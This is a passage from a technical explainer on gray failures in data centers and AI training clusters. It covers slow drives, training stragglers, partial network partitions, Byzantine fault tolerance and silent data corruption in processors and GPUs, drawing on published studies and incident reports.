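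Perseus, the eventual solution, accounts for each drive's workload. For each machine, it discards outliers and fits a curve of write latency against data written per second. The curve gives an upper limit on normal latency at each level of traffic. If a drive stays above the limit for most of a five-minute period, Perseus records a slow event. Flagging every drive with one such event could produce 6,000 suspects on a bad day, so Perseus adds up the severity and length of each drive's events over 15 days and reports only the drives with high totals.

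Lu and colleagues tested Perseus on records from about 41,000 drives, of which 315 were known to be slow. Precision is the share of flagged drives that were slow, and recall is the share of slow drives that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits set by engineers | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Simple comparison with peers | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Perseus | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The perfect recall is less impressive than it looks because Perseus itself had found 304 of the 315 slow drives, so the test set probably contains few of the kind it tends to miss.

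Software scheduling, not defective hardware, had slowed 252 of the 315 slow drives. In one cluster, each machine had 76 disks, and the software assigned disk number d to thread d mod n, where n was the number of working disks. With all 76 working, every disk had its own thread. When one crashed, n fell to 75, and disks 0 and 75 had to share thread 0, which slowed both even though they were healthy. Perseus correctly flagged both as slow, but replacing them would not have fixed the slowdown.

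Perseus can also miss a fault in a part that all of a machine's drives share, because they all slow down together.

Gunawi and colleagues warn that switching off a slow part can be risky, even though most systems cope well with a part that has stopped. In one deployment, some machines were 10 to 20 percent slow, but removing them would have reduced availability and might have lost data. IASO isolates only one copy at a time for a similar reason.

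### Training jobs wait for the slowest worker

Companies train large AI models on hundreds or thousands of GPUs, processors that can do many calculations in parallel. In a common arrangement, each worker (a GPU and the program that controls it) processes its own share of the data, and then all the workers combine their results before starting the next step. With n workers,

step time ≈ max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

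If 1,023 workers finish a training step in 10 seconds and one takes 13, every worker spends 13 seconds on the step, and the job wastes nearly a quarter of its GPU time. A worker that holds up the others is called a straggler, whatever the cause. Backup workers are a common remedy in other systems, but they suit training poorly because the workers have to synchronize so often.

Two studies of stragglers disagree about the cause. In a study by Wu and colleagues, cited in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), 59 percent of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs had fail-slow stragglers and finished 34.59 percent late on average. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 jobs at ByteDance and found that stragglers made 42.5 percent of them at least 10 percent slower, and that hardware was rarely the cause.

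| | Wu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs studied | 27 large jobs | 3,079 jobs with at least 128 GPUs |
| Cluster | Shared | Reserved for training |
| Jobs affected | 59% | 42.5% |
| Average delay of affected jobs | 34.59% | About 28% |
| GPU hours lost | About 17% (estimated) | 10.4% |

The 17 percent is a rough estimate that assumes jobs of equal size. If 59 percent of jobs take 34.59 percent longer, total time rises by about 20 percent, and that extra time is 17 percent of the new total.

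Lin and colleagues recorded how long each operation in a job took and which operations had to wait for others. They then simulated the same job with every operation of a given type taking the same time. The slowdown is

S = T / T_ideal

where T is the simulated time with the recorded delays and T_ideal is the time without stragglers. The share of GPU hours wasted is 1 − 1/S. When they deliberately slowed one worker in a test job, the measured slowdowns were 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03, and the simulator's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

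To find out how much faulty machines mattered, they simulated each slowed job again with only its slowest 3 percent of workers restored to normal speed. This recovered more than half of the lost time in only 1.7 percent of the slowed jobs, but those jobs had taken 3.04 times as long as they should have.

Uneven work was a much more common cause. Many jobs split a model's layers among groups of workers that pass data along in sequence, and the last group has an extra calculation to do. In 39.3 percent of jobs, this group accounted for at least half of the slowdown. Text length mattered too, because part of the computation grows with the square of a text's length. One text of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 32 times as much of this computation as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each. Some workers also paused at different times to clear unused memory. When engineers made all the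 workers in one job pause together, the job ran 12.6 percent faster.

Differences between the clusters may explain part of the disagreement. ByteDance's jobs rarely interfered with each other because they didn't share machines and the network had spare capacity. Wu and colleagues studied a shared cluster, where jobs did interfere with each other. The two groups also looked for different things. According to Lin and colleagues, the earlier study overlooked slowdowns that affect most of a job's steps, the pattern that unevenly divided work usually produces.

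The 59 percent figure also comes from a small sample, 16 of 27 jobs, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 41 to 75 percent. Lin and colleagues' 42.5 percent falls inside that interval, so the gap between the two studies' straggler rates may be due to chance. The difference in their findings about causes is harder to attribute to chance.

If independent hardware faults were the main cause, larger jobs should slow down more often. With eight GPUs per machine and one machine in 100 slow, a 512-GPU job would have a 47 percent chance of including a slow machine, and a 1,024-GPU job a 72 percent chance. Lin and colleagues found no clear link between a job's size and its slowdown, which fits their view that hardware matters less. However, they note that engineers monitor and tune the largest jobs more carefully.

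The study's data may also understate the role of hardware. ByteDance's health checks presumably keep some slow machines out of training. The study excluded jobs that had restarted more than 15 times or had unusable records, leaving 38.2 percent of the jobs. It also couldn't analyze some slowdowns within groups of GPUs that share the work of a single layer. The finding that hardware is seldom the cause is therefore best supported for well-maintained clusters.

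### Finding slow machines in training clusters

*Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes serious hardware problems in Amazon training clusters. It uses the term "grey nodes" for machines that pass the standard tests but slow down in real work. These tests are short and mainly check that the GPUs calculate correctly and can communicate, so they can miss a GPU that overheats during a long run. In one comparison, a GPU at 50 degrees Celsius ran at 1.93 gigahertz, and one at 77 degrees ran 28 percent slower, at 1.38 gigahertz.

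Network faults can also escape these tests. Each GPU normally has its own network adapter. When one adapter failed, the communication software sent its traffic through another GPU's adapter without raising a hardware alarm. The second adapter then carried twice its usual traffic, and each training step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4.

Guard compares each machine's temperature, clock speed, power use and network performance with those of other machines in the same job. It flags a machine only if several of these measures stay abnormal for some time. If training hasn't slowed, the flagged machine stays in the job under closer watch. If training is about 10 percent slower, engineers wait until the job next saves its progress before replacing the machine. If it is at least 20 percent slower, they replace the machine and restart the job immediately. Removed machines must go through one to two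 hours of realistic tests, alone and in pairs, before they can return.

Guard wrongly flagged 12.4 percent of 1,000 healthy samples and missed 7.8 percent of 1,000 degraded ones. At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 machines were slow, Guard would catch about 18 of them but also flag about 122 healthy ones. Most flagged machines would be healthy, which is a good reason to begin with low-effort, reversible repairs, as Liu and colleagues do.

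Training used 5 percent of the GPUs' theoretical computing capacity with the standard tests alone and 17 percent with the full system. The average time between failures rose from 6.6 hours to 16.7 hours. These results come from a production training effort that lasted several months, so other improvements made during that time may have contributed.

The 504-GPU cluster in Lablup's report had no tool for measuring the speed of each training step, so operators discovered slow machines only by noticing that some training sessions ran more slowly than others. Over 73 days, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators excluded a machine from a job. At least two of those three had repeatedly slowed training. Operators sometimes excluded machines as a precaution, so the count doesn't measure hardware faults exactly.

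The two reports also differ on how large a test needs to be. Liu and colleagues found that tests on two machines were enough to reveal most communication faults. A faulty link can slow down even a pair of machines. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared when about 60 machines used the same storage at once, but not in tests with two to four.

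## Networks that fail only between some machines

A test with two machines checks only the connection between them. In a large network, that connection can fail while both machines still reach all the others. Every machine is still working, but each of the two marks the other as down while the rest mark both as up.

A network partition is a fault that stops some machines from communicating. Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues distinguish three kinds in *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (2018). A complete partition splits the machines into two groups with no connection between them. A partial partition cuts two groups off from each other while a third group can still reach both. A one-way partition, which they call "simplex", lets traffic through in only one direction.

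One-way partitions are rare, but ordinary heartbeats fail to detect them. In one case, a primary server lost all its incoming packets while its heartbeats still reached the backup server, so the backup never took over and the system hung.

### Three machines and one broken connection

Suppose machines A, B and C work together, A is the leader, and the connection between A and B breaks.

| Machine | Can reach | Treats as dead |
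|---|---|---|
| A | C | B |
| B | C | A |
| C | A and B | Neither |

In the database MongoDB, A and B held the data, and C was an arbiter, which broke ties. This network break could set off an endless series of elections.

1. B stopped receiving A's heartbeats and called an election.
2. B was the only candidate, so C voted for it. B became the leader, and C told A to step down.
3. A received no heartbeats from B. After missing three, it called an election and won it with C's vote.
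4. C told B to step down, and the cycle repeated until the connection recovered.

MongoDB served no client requests during an election, so the database kept becoming unavailable although all three machines were running.

The search engine Elasticsearch could lose data after the same break. C voted for B even though C could still reach A, so both A and B acted as leader and accepted writes. When the connection recovered, the machine with the lower ID remained leader. If that was A, B replaced its data with A's, which erased the writes that B had confirmed to clients during the break.

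Majority voting is meant to prevent such conflicts, and it helps in a complete partition because the two sides have no machine in common and can't both contain a majority. In a partial partition, two majorities can form because they can share a machine. With three machines, A and C are a majority, and so are B and C. Many systems therefore give each election a numbered term and let each machine vote only once per term. That stops C from electing two leaders in the same term, but A and B can still depose each other in successive terms.

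Data can also disappear without an election. In HBase, another database, a master assigns data to servers, which write their logs to a shared file system. If a server loses contact with the master but not with the file system, the master treats it as crashed and gives its logs to another server. The first server still accepts writes, and if it starts a new log, the entries in that log are lost because the master has no record of the log.

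Here the observer declares a working server dead. The opposite mistake occurs in systems that leave the choice of leader to ZooKeeper. *Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure in which the other machines lose contact with the leader but ZooKeeper can still reach it. ZooKeeper keeps the leader in place, and the others typically stop work because they can't reach it. This is a gray failure in the strict sense, with ZooKeeper as the observer.

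### What the failure reports show

Alquraan and colleagues studied 136 failures in 25 widely used systems. They took 88 from public bug trackers and 16 from reports by the testing project Jepsen, and found the other 32 with their own testing tool. Partial partitions caused 29 percent of the failures, complete partitions 69 percent and one-way partitions 2 percent.

The same research group then studied partial partitions in *Toward a Generic Fault Tolerance Technique for Partial Network Partitioning* (Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2020). That study covered 51 failures in 12 systems, according to the University of Waterloo, where the group works. The 2022 version added one system and three failures.

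| | All partitions (2018) | Partial partitions (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures studied | 136 | 54 |
| Systems | 25 | 13 |
| Catastrophic failures | 104 | 42 |
| Failures with no warning to the user | 90% | 81.5% |
| Needed at most three events besides the partition | 83% | 67% |
| Could result from cutting off a single machine | 88% | 100% |
| Reproducible with three machines | 83% | 76% |

"Catastrophic" here means the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, for example by losing data. The events were ordinary, such as a read, a write or the start of an election. Five machines were enough to reproduce every failure in both studies. In the 2018 study, 21 percent of the failures left damage that remained after the network recovered.

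Some operators try to limit the harm by letting clients reach only one side of a partition. That would not have prevented 64 percent of the failures in the 2018 study or 59 percent of those in the 2022 study, because those failures could happen even when clients reached only one side or neither.

These percentages describe reported bugs, not the chance that a partition will do damage. Both studies left out low-priority reports, which probably raised the share of catastrophic failures, and Elasticsearch accounts for 17 of the 54 partial-partition failures. The two samples also probably overlap. The finding that small tests can reproduce the failures depends less on how the researchers chose their cases. It suggests that developers had not tested for this kind of fault, as does the fact that most fixes for partial-partition failures changed the design of a mechanism instead of correcting a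 coding error.

### Why common defenses fail

Alkhatib and colleagues examined nine systems with defenses against partial partitions and found four approaches.

The database VoltDB looks for the largest group of machines that can all reach one another and shuts down the rest. If the surviving group lacks even one shard (a portion of the data), the whole database shuts down. VoltDB keeps several copies of each shard, but when there are many shards, losing every copy of at least one can still be likely. Suppose each shard has three copies on randomly chosen machines and 5 of 50 machines shut down. The chance that those five held every copy of a particular shard is only 1 in 1,960, but with 2,000 shards, the chance of losing at least one is about 64 percent. In Alkhatib and colleagues' analysis, cutting off 10 percent of the machines gave a better than even chance of a complete shutdown.

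RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs, had each machine ask its neighbors about any machine it couldn't reach. If a neighbor could reach it, the partition was partial, and under one setting the asking machine then paused. But machines on both sides of the break came to the same conclusion, so when researchers cut one machine off from 13 others in a 15-machine cluster, 12 machines typically paused. RabbitMQ's *Clustering and Network Partitions* states that version 4.3.0 removed these strategies, and its replicated components now use Raft, a widely used method for electing a leader and agreeing on a shared log.

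A third defense is to check a reported failure before acting on it. MongoDB machines now ignore a call for an election if they can still reach the current leader. This stops the endless elections, but the same idea failed when Elasticsearch applied it to copying data. A machine holding the main copy reported that it couldn't reach the machine meant to receive a second copy. The master could reach both, so it ignored the report, and the data became unavailable.

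HBase takes the fourth approach and disables a machine that appears to have failed. Before reassigning a server's data, the master renames the data's directory on the shared file system so the old server can no longer write there. This protects the data even if the server has not crashed, but in that case it leaves a working machine idle. Each mechanism in a system also needs its own version of this safeguard.

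### Routing around the break

In a partial partition, the two sides are still connected through the machines that can reach both. Nifty, the researchers' own system, uses that path. A Nifty process on every machine sends a heartbeat to every other machine five times a second and counts a connection as broken after three missed heartbeats. Each heartbeat also lists the sender's distance in hops to every other machine. If the connection between A and B breaks, the Nifty process on A uses these lists to calculate that B is two hops away through C. Nifty then changes the hardware address on A's packets for B so that they go to C, which forwards them.

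The database or message system running on top of Nifty needs no changes. It doesn't have to decide which side should survive, as long as Nifty reroutes traffic before the system's own timeouts expire.

Alkhatib and colleagues tested seven systems with a partition that left only one machine connected to both sides. Without Nifty, MongoDB, VoltDB and the message system ActiveMQ stopped completely, the file system HDFS failed almost all writes, and the other three lost about half their throughput. With Nifty, no machine paused or shut down. Six systems lost 2 to 6.7 percent of their throughput, and average latency rose by 3 to 7.8 percent. HDFS lost up to 45 percent because so much copied data had to pass through the connecting machine. When the researchers changed HDFS to keep all copies of new data on machines that could reach each other directly, throughput returned to about its normal level.

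When there was no partition, Nifty reduced total network throughput by 3.5 percent on 100 machines. Its heartbeat traffic grows with the square of the cluster's size, from about 50,000 messages a second for 100 machines to 5 million for 1,000, so it does not suit very large clusters. It also works only within a single data center, and it can't help with a complete partition, where no path remains.

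### Cloudflare's six-minute fault

On November 2, 2020, a switch at the internet company Cloudflare malfunctioned for six minutes and set off an outage of six hours and 33 minutes. Lianza and Snook give the company's account in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*. Each rack of servers had two switches that shared the traffic, and either could carry all of it. The faulty switch stopped forwarding some packets but kept running protocols that showed its links as up. If it had failed completely, the servers would have moved their traffic to the other switch. Instead, as in the Azure core-switch case, they kept using the bad one. A monitor detected that the switch wasn't answering pings and raised alerts, but the automatic failover relied on different evidence.

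The rack held one of three machines running etcd, a program that, like ZooKeeper, stores data shared by other systems. Traffic between nodes 1 and 3 went through the faulty switch, but node 2 could reach both. Node 1 lost contact with node 3, the leader, and repeatedly called elections, voting for itself each time, while node 2 voted for node 3. Etcd uses Raft, which blocks writes during an election, so the cluster was read-only until the switch recovered.

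By then, the software that managed Cloudflare's databases had already promoted replicas to replace the primary copies in two database clusters, because the clusters couldn't record in etcd that those primaries were healthy. A bug then forced the software to rebuild all the other replicas. One of the databases handled logins and authentication for Cloudflare's programming interface (API), and its new primary couldn't carry the load alone. At times only 75 percent of API requests succeeded, and Cloudflare's dashboard was up to 80 times slower than usual. Service returned to normal when the first rebuilt replica came online.

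Lianza and Snook called the switch failure Byzantine because the etcd nodes had conflicting views of the cluster. But nothing in their account suggests that an etcd node sent false or contradictory messages, as a Byzantine component can. Node 1 could not reach node 3 but node 2 could, and each acted on what it observed. Other engineers pointed out that a better term was "omission fault", in which some messages go missing but those that arrive are correct. Lianza and Snook accepted this in a postscript.

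The difference matters for the repair, because a system can tolerate omission faults with simpler protocols than Byzantine faults require. An addition to Raft called PreVote would probably have prevented the repeated elections. With PreVote, a machine requests provisional votes from the others before it calls an election, and any machine still receiving messages from the leader rejects the request. Node 2 would have rejected node 1's request, leaving node 1 one vote short of a majority.

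PreVote can cause a different problem, however. Suppose the leader of a five-machine cluster can reach only one other machine, and a third machine has crashed. The leader can't commit writes without a majority, but the machine that still receives its messages won't vote for a new leader. The other two working machines can't form a majority without that vote, so the cluster stays stuck. To prevent this, the leader has to step down when it can't reach a majority.

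*MultiPaxos Made Complete* (2024) argues that a well-designed failure detector is enough to make this kind of leader-based agreement resilient to partial partitions, with no extra overhead. That is plausible for elections, where a cluster needs only one leader that can reach a majority. But the detector wouldn't help a client that can't reach that leader, or an HBase server cut off from its master. Nifty can repair broken connections between a system's own machines, whatever the connections are used for.

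Cloudflare is also experimenting with a system that doesn't need a leader. *Introducing Meerkat* (Larisch, Halley and Leite) describes a service in which any machine can get a write accepted if it can reach a majority. Agreement usually takes three round trips between machines, or one when the optional leader proposes the write. Cloudflare has tested the service with up to 50 replicas around the world but hasn't put it into production.

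### Links that go up and down

Nifty's rule of three missed heartbeats works for a connection that breaks and stays broken. A flapping link repeatedly fails and recovers. If each failure lasts 300 milliseconds, the link never misses more than two heartbeats in a row, so Nifty keeps using it. A shorter timeout would catch these interruptions, but it could also make the network reroute traffic every time the link changed state.

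In *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, Borrill (2026) argues that link flapping is a fundamental problem for AI training clusters. Machines may not immediately detect that a link they use has changed state, and until they do, they act on an outdated map of the network. Borrill calls this mismatch a "ghost". If a system detects breaks only through a timeout of T seconds, the ghost lasts at least T seconds.

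That much is true almost by definition, as Borrill acknowledges, but how much harm ghosts do is less clear. Borrill writes that a cluster with more than 10 million optical links would have a flap every 48 seconds. This figure comes from an industry slide, which assumes that each link flaps once every 300,000 hours on average, and Borrill has not checked it independently. At that rate, 10 million links would produce a flap every 108 seconds, and a flap every 48 seconds would require 22.5 million links. Borrill also writes that a cluster with 10 million links would have a permanent link failure every few days, but the slide's assumptions imply one an hour.

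Flapping plays a smaller role in production data. In figures from He and colleagues that Borrill cites, link flapping accounted for 3.9 percent of terminated training tasks, and network problems of all kinds accounted for 20.1 percent. Borrill attributes the full 20.1 percent to outdated information in networks about their own layout. But half of those terminations came from communication timeouts between GPUs, which a slow or crashed machine can also cause. However, a count of terminated tasks leaves out flaps that only slowed training.

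Borrill proposes a link protocol that echoes all data back to the sender, so that both ends know when a transfer has succeeded. If the echo doesn't arrive, the protocol records the link's state as "in doubt" until other evidence, such as from a third machine connected to both ends, can settle it. The paper reports no measurements of this protocol, and in the 2026 revision Borrill withdrew an earlier claim that it eliminates ghosts.

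### Finding a link that loses a few packets

A link that loses 1 percent of its packets is still connected, so a map that shows it as working is correct. Heartbeats are poor at detecting this kind of loss. With 3 percent loss, Nifty would miss three heartbeats in a row only about once every two hours, and it would mark the link as working again when the next heartbeat arrived.

SpraySense, the detection system that Krebs and colleagues built for AI training networks, counts the training traffic itself. Since these networks spread each flow over all available paths, each of a flow's k paths should deliver about λ = N/k of its N packets. The receiving switch counts the packets from each path and raises an alarm if a count falls below

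t = λ − s√λ

where s sets how large a shortfall to tolerate. If switches choose paths at random, the count on a healthy path has a standard deviation of about √λ. With 100,000 packets expected on each path, that is 316. A loss rate of 1 percent removes about 1,000 packets, which stands out, but a loss rate of 0.1 percent removes only 100, which is well within normal variation.

The loss grows in proportion to λ, but the variation grows only in proportion to the square root of λ, so a loss rate one third as high takes about nine times as many packets to detect. The test results fit this closely. To detect loss without errors on a network with eight top-level switches, SpraySense needed 7,000 packets per path when the loss rate was 1.5 percent and 60,000 when it was 0.5 percent.

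Choosing s requires a tradeoff between missed faults and false alarms. With random spreading and a limit of three standard deviations, a healthy path would fall below the threshold about once in 740 measurements. On a network with 64 paths, about one flow in 12 would produce a false alarm. Krebs and colleagues chose s by testing different values.

Real networks also have links that are out of service, and competing flows can then make packets spread unevenly across paths even without a fault. To avoid this, each sending switch gives one flow at a time the highest priority when choosing paths, so other traffic doesn't affect how that flow's packets spread. An alarm identifies a path of two links, one up to a top-level switch and one down from it. A central monitor finds the faulty link by looking for a link that appears in several alarms involving different switches.

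In one test, Krebs and colleagues made a link start dropping 1 percent of its packets just before the 12th round of communication. SpraySense raised an alarm as soon as that round ended, while ordinary packet-rate measurements showed no distinctive change. In simulations with 64 top-level switches, SpraySense detected 1.5 percent loss within one training step of a large language model and 0.5 percent loss within five, both without errors.

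SpraySense depends on large flows that spread evenly over many paths, which AI training produces but many other services don't. It can't check links that carry no training traffic, and if only two of the switches that connect servers to the network exchange data, it can't tell which of a path's two links is faulty. Krebs and colleagues injected faults only into links between switches, so their results don't show how well it handles a bad cable between a server and its first switch.

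## Components that give wrong or conflicting answers

A component with a Byzantine fault may send wrong or contradictory data, whereas a faulty switch like Cloudflare's may lose packets, but those that arrive are usually correct. Tolerating a Byzantine fault takes more replicas and messages than tolerating a crash, and the designers of most data-center systems assume such faults won't happen.

### Three generals and one traitor

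Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined an army camped around a city, whose generals communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send any message they like. A solution has to guarantee two things:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, the loyal lieutenants obey the commander's order.

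With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 then reports that the commander's order was to retreat. Either the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander is the traitor, sent each lieutenant a different order, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack.

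Lieutenant 2 can reason in the same way. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 received a direct order to retreat and has to obey it. One loyal lieutenant then attacks while the other retreats.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order they received to the other two, then follows the majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two correct copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

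In general, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. If 3m generals could do it, three generals could each simulate m of them. A single traitor among the three would control only m of the simulated generals, so the three could cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

Three generals are enough to tolerate one traitor if they sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants know that the commander is the traitor, and both can follow a fixed rule, such as retreating.

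A hardware fault can make a machine give conflicting information to different parts of a system, without any malice. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty input unit that puts a weak signal on a wire, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1.

### How many replicas a service needs

The same limit follows from the way replicas vote. If a service has n replicas and up to f of them may be faulty, it can't wait for more than n − f answers, because the other f may never come. Any two groups of n − f replicas have at least this many members in common:

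2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

The shared members stop one group from contradicting the other. If replicas can only crash, one shared member is enough, because any replica that answers is correct. So n − 2f must be at least 1, which gives n ≥ 2f + 1. If faults can be Byzantine, up to f of the shared members may be faulty, so the groups need f + 1 members in common to ensure that at least one is correct. Then n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

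| Faults to tolerate | Kind of fault | Replicas | Quorum | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | Crash | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| f = 1 | Byzantine | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| f = 2 | Crash | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| f = 2 | Byzantine | 7 | 5 | 3 |

With only three replicas, a Byzantine replica B could approve one write with A and a conflicting write with C. A correct B would approve at most one of them.

Signatures don't lower this number in an asynchronous system. The signed solution for three generals needs a known limit on message delay so that a general can tell when a message is missing. Without such a limit, the f replicas that didn't answer may be correct but slow, while f of those that answered are faulty.

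### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented a protocol, usually called PBFT, that was fast enough for a real file service. One replica, the primary, puts requests in order, and the others are backups.

1. A client sends a request to the primary.
2. In the pre-prepare round, the primary gives the request a sequence number and sends it to every backup.
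3. In the prepare round, each backup that accepts the number tells all the other replicas. Once a replica has the primary's proposal and matching messages from 2f backups, it knows that a quorum has accepted the same request under that number.
4. In the commit round, each replica tells all the others that it has reached this point. When a replica has 2f + 1 matching commit messages, including its own, it carries out the request.
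5. Every replica sends its result to the client, which accepts a result once f + 1 replicas agree on it. At least one of those must be correct.

If a request takes too long, the backups vote to move to another primary. The commit round preserves the decision through this change, because any later quorum will include a correct replica that has a record of it.

For each request, the replicas send one another n − 1 pre-prepare messages, (n − 1)² prepare messages and n(n − 1) commit messages, or 2n(n − 1) in total. That is 24 with four replicas and 84 with seven. A crash-only protocol like ZooKeeper's needs only a proposal, an acknowledgment and a commit message for each follower, or 3(n − 1) in total. That is 6 with three replicas and 12 with five.

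In a standard file-system test, Castro and Liskov's service was only 3 percent slower than an ordinary file server, but it needed four machines to do the work of one.

### Why most data centers assume crashes

Lamport and colleagues expected protection against arbitrary faults to have high overhead. They wrote that the only way to reduce this overhead was to assume something about how components fail, for example that a computer may fail to respond but never responds incorrectly. Most data-center systems are designed on this assumption.

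One company usually runs all the machines in such a system, so it has less reason to worry that one of them is malicious. Colyer's review *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015) compares the protocol to extra security on the front door of a house whose windows are open. An attacker who controls the machines running a core service can probably do a lot of harm without subverting the protocol's vote.

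Replicas also tend to run the same software. The 3f + 1 rule protects a service only while at most f replicas are faulty, and a shared bug can make every replica give the same wrong answer at once. Copies of one AI model that vote on an answer have a similar weakness.

Suppose each of four replicas has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same day is about 6 in a million. If they also share a bug with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing that day, the bug is about 17 times as likely as independent failures to defeat the vote.

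In N-version programming, different teams write each replica's software from the same specification. Demirbas, in the review *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), notes that this is difficult and does not always work, because developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

These are good reasons not to run PBFT everywhere, but they don't show that components never give wrong answers. The argument from shared bugs is also weaker for hardware. A defective chip normally affects only its own machine, so other machines running the same software can still outvote it.

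### A corrupted message at Amazon

On July 20, 2008, wrong data brought down S3, Amazon's storage service. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008), error rates began climbing in all of S3's data centers at 8:40 a.m. Pacific time, and ten minutes later very few requests were succeeding. Network Computing's *Amazon S3 Suffers Outage* (2008) reports that service in Europe was back to normal at about 3 p.m. and service in the United States at about 5 p.m.

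Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, wrote in *Root Cause* (2008) that the cause was single-bit corruption in internal messages about the system's state. S3's servers spread these messages by gossip. Each server passes what it knows to a few others, which do the same, so wrong information spreads as efficiently as correct information.

Amazon protected customers' data with MD5 checksums, which are short numbers calculated from the data that will almost certainly no longer match if the data changes. Data Center Knowledge reported that Amazon had no such protection on the state messages, so it didn't detect the corruption before it had spread throughout the system. A month earlier, a single load balancer had corrupted some customers' files, and that problem affected customers who were using MD5 to verify their data.

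*TCP Checksums Are Not Enough* (2008) uses the S3 outage to argue that applications shouldn't rely on the checksums in network software. TCP's checksum adds up the data in 16-bit pieces, so it detects any single flipped bit but not two pieces that have swapped places. If the S3 messages traveled over TCP, the bit therefore probably flipped somewhere the checksum didn't cover, such as in a server's memory.

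Backups can also copy corrupted data. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* describes pairs of processes in which the primary regularly sends its state to a backup. When the primary's data became corrupted, it sent the corrupted data to the backup. The primary crashed, and the backup took over and crashed for the same reason.

The S3 outage is good evidence that components can fail without crashing, but weaker evidence that systems should use Byzantine agreement, because a checksum on each state message could have let servers discard the corrupted ones with far less overhead.

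### Processors that calculate wrongly

A checksum can't help when a processor calculates the wrong value, because the checksum will match that value. If the hardware raises no error, the result is silent data corruption.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traced one case at Facebook. A program that decompressed stored files first calculated each file's size and skipped any file whose size was zero. Some files that contained data went missing. The machine responsible had logged no errors and seemed healthy, and its errors seemed random because the program spread its work over many processor cores. When the engineers ran the work on one core at a time, they found that core 59 consistently calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly gave 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52.

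To find the faulty instruction, Facebook engineers cut 430,000 lines of machine-level code down to 60 that still reproduced the error. The company then tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with silent errors.

Google found the same problem in a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines, according to *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021). Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* quotes Hochschild on one that encrypted data incorrectly, so that only the same core could decrypt it, which means a test that encrypted and decrypted a file on that core would have passed.

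*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses more recent figures from Google to estimate that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms. These are probably underestimates, because the tests don't find every bad chip. The median defective processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. For defective machine learning chips, the figure was about one every 45 days.

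Testing before deployment finds few of these chips. On one widely used server platform at Google, it caught 12 percent of the machines with defective chips. Further tests after deployment found 29 percent, and checks built into critical services found 10 percent. The other 49 percent came to light through indirect evidence, such as repeated crashes, so a chip that sometimes crashes can be easier to find than one that only gives wrong answers. One rule flags a processor core if at least 80 percent of a machine's operating-system crashes in a month happen on that core, provided there are at least five crashes in at least three different parts of the code. More than 70 percent of the flagged cores turned out to cause silent corruption.

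### Wrong answers in AI training

When the workers in a training job combine their results, one wrong value can reach all of them. Three companies' figures suggest that a large training job meets silent corruption about once every week or two:

- Google's Gemini team estimated one event every one to two weeks, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, report.
- Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs and attributed roughly 1.4 percent of them to silent corruption, according to Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*. That is about one every eight days.
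- At ByteDance, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU hours. For a job with 10,000 GPUs, that is also about one every eight days.

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the companies counted different things. Meta's figure covers problems that engineers recognized as hardware failures. At ByteDance, only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, so Meta may have had many more incidents that nobody noticed. Silent corruption also affects more than one manufacturer's chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the faults Meta had to deal with when it began training on AMD GPUs.

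Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that the usual stress tests miss more than 60 percent of such devices. Some of the GPUs failed only in certain calculations or on numbers of a certain size. Error counters, clock speeds and temperatures gave no useful warning. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in testing before deployment, and 40 percent appeared after about a year in service. Zheng and colleagues attribute the late failures to wear, while Mitra and colleagues stress manufacturing defects that tests miss, some of which cause errors only later. Under either explanation, chips that pass their tests when new need to be tested again later.

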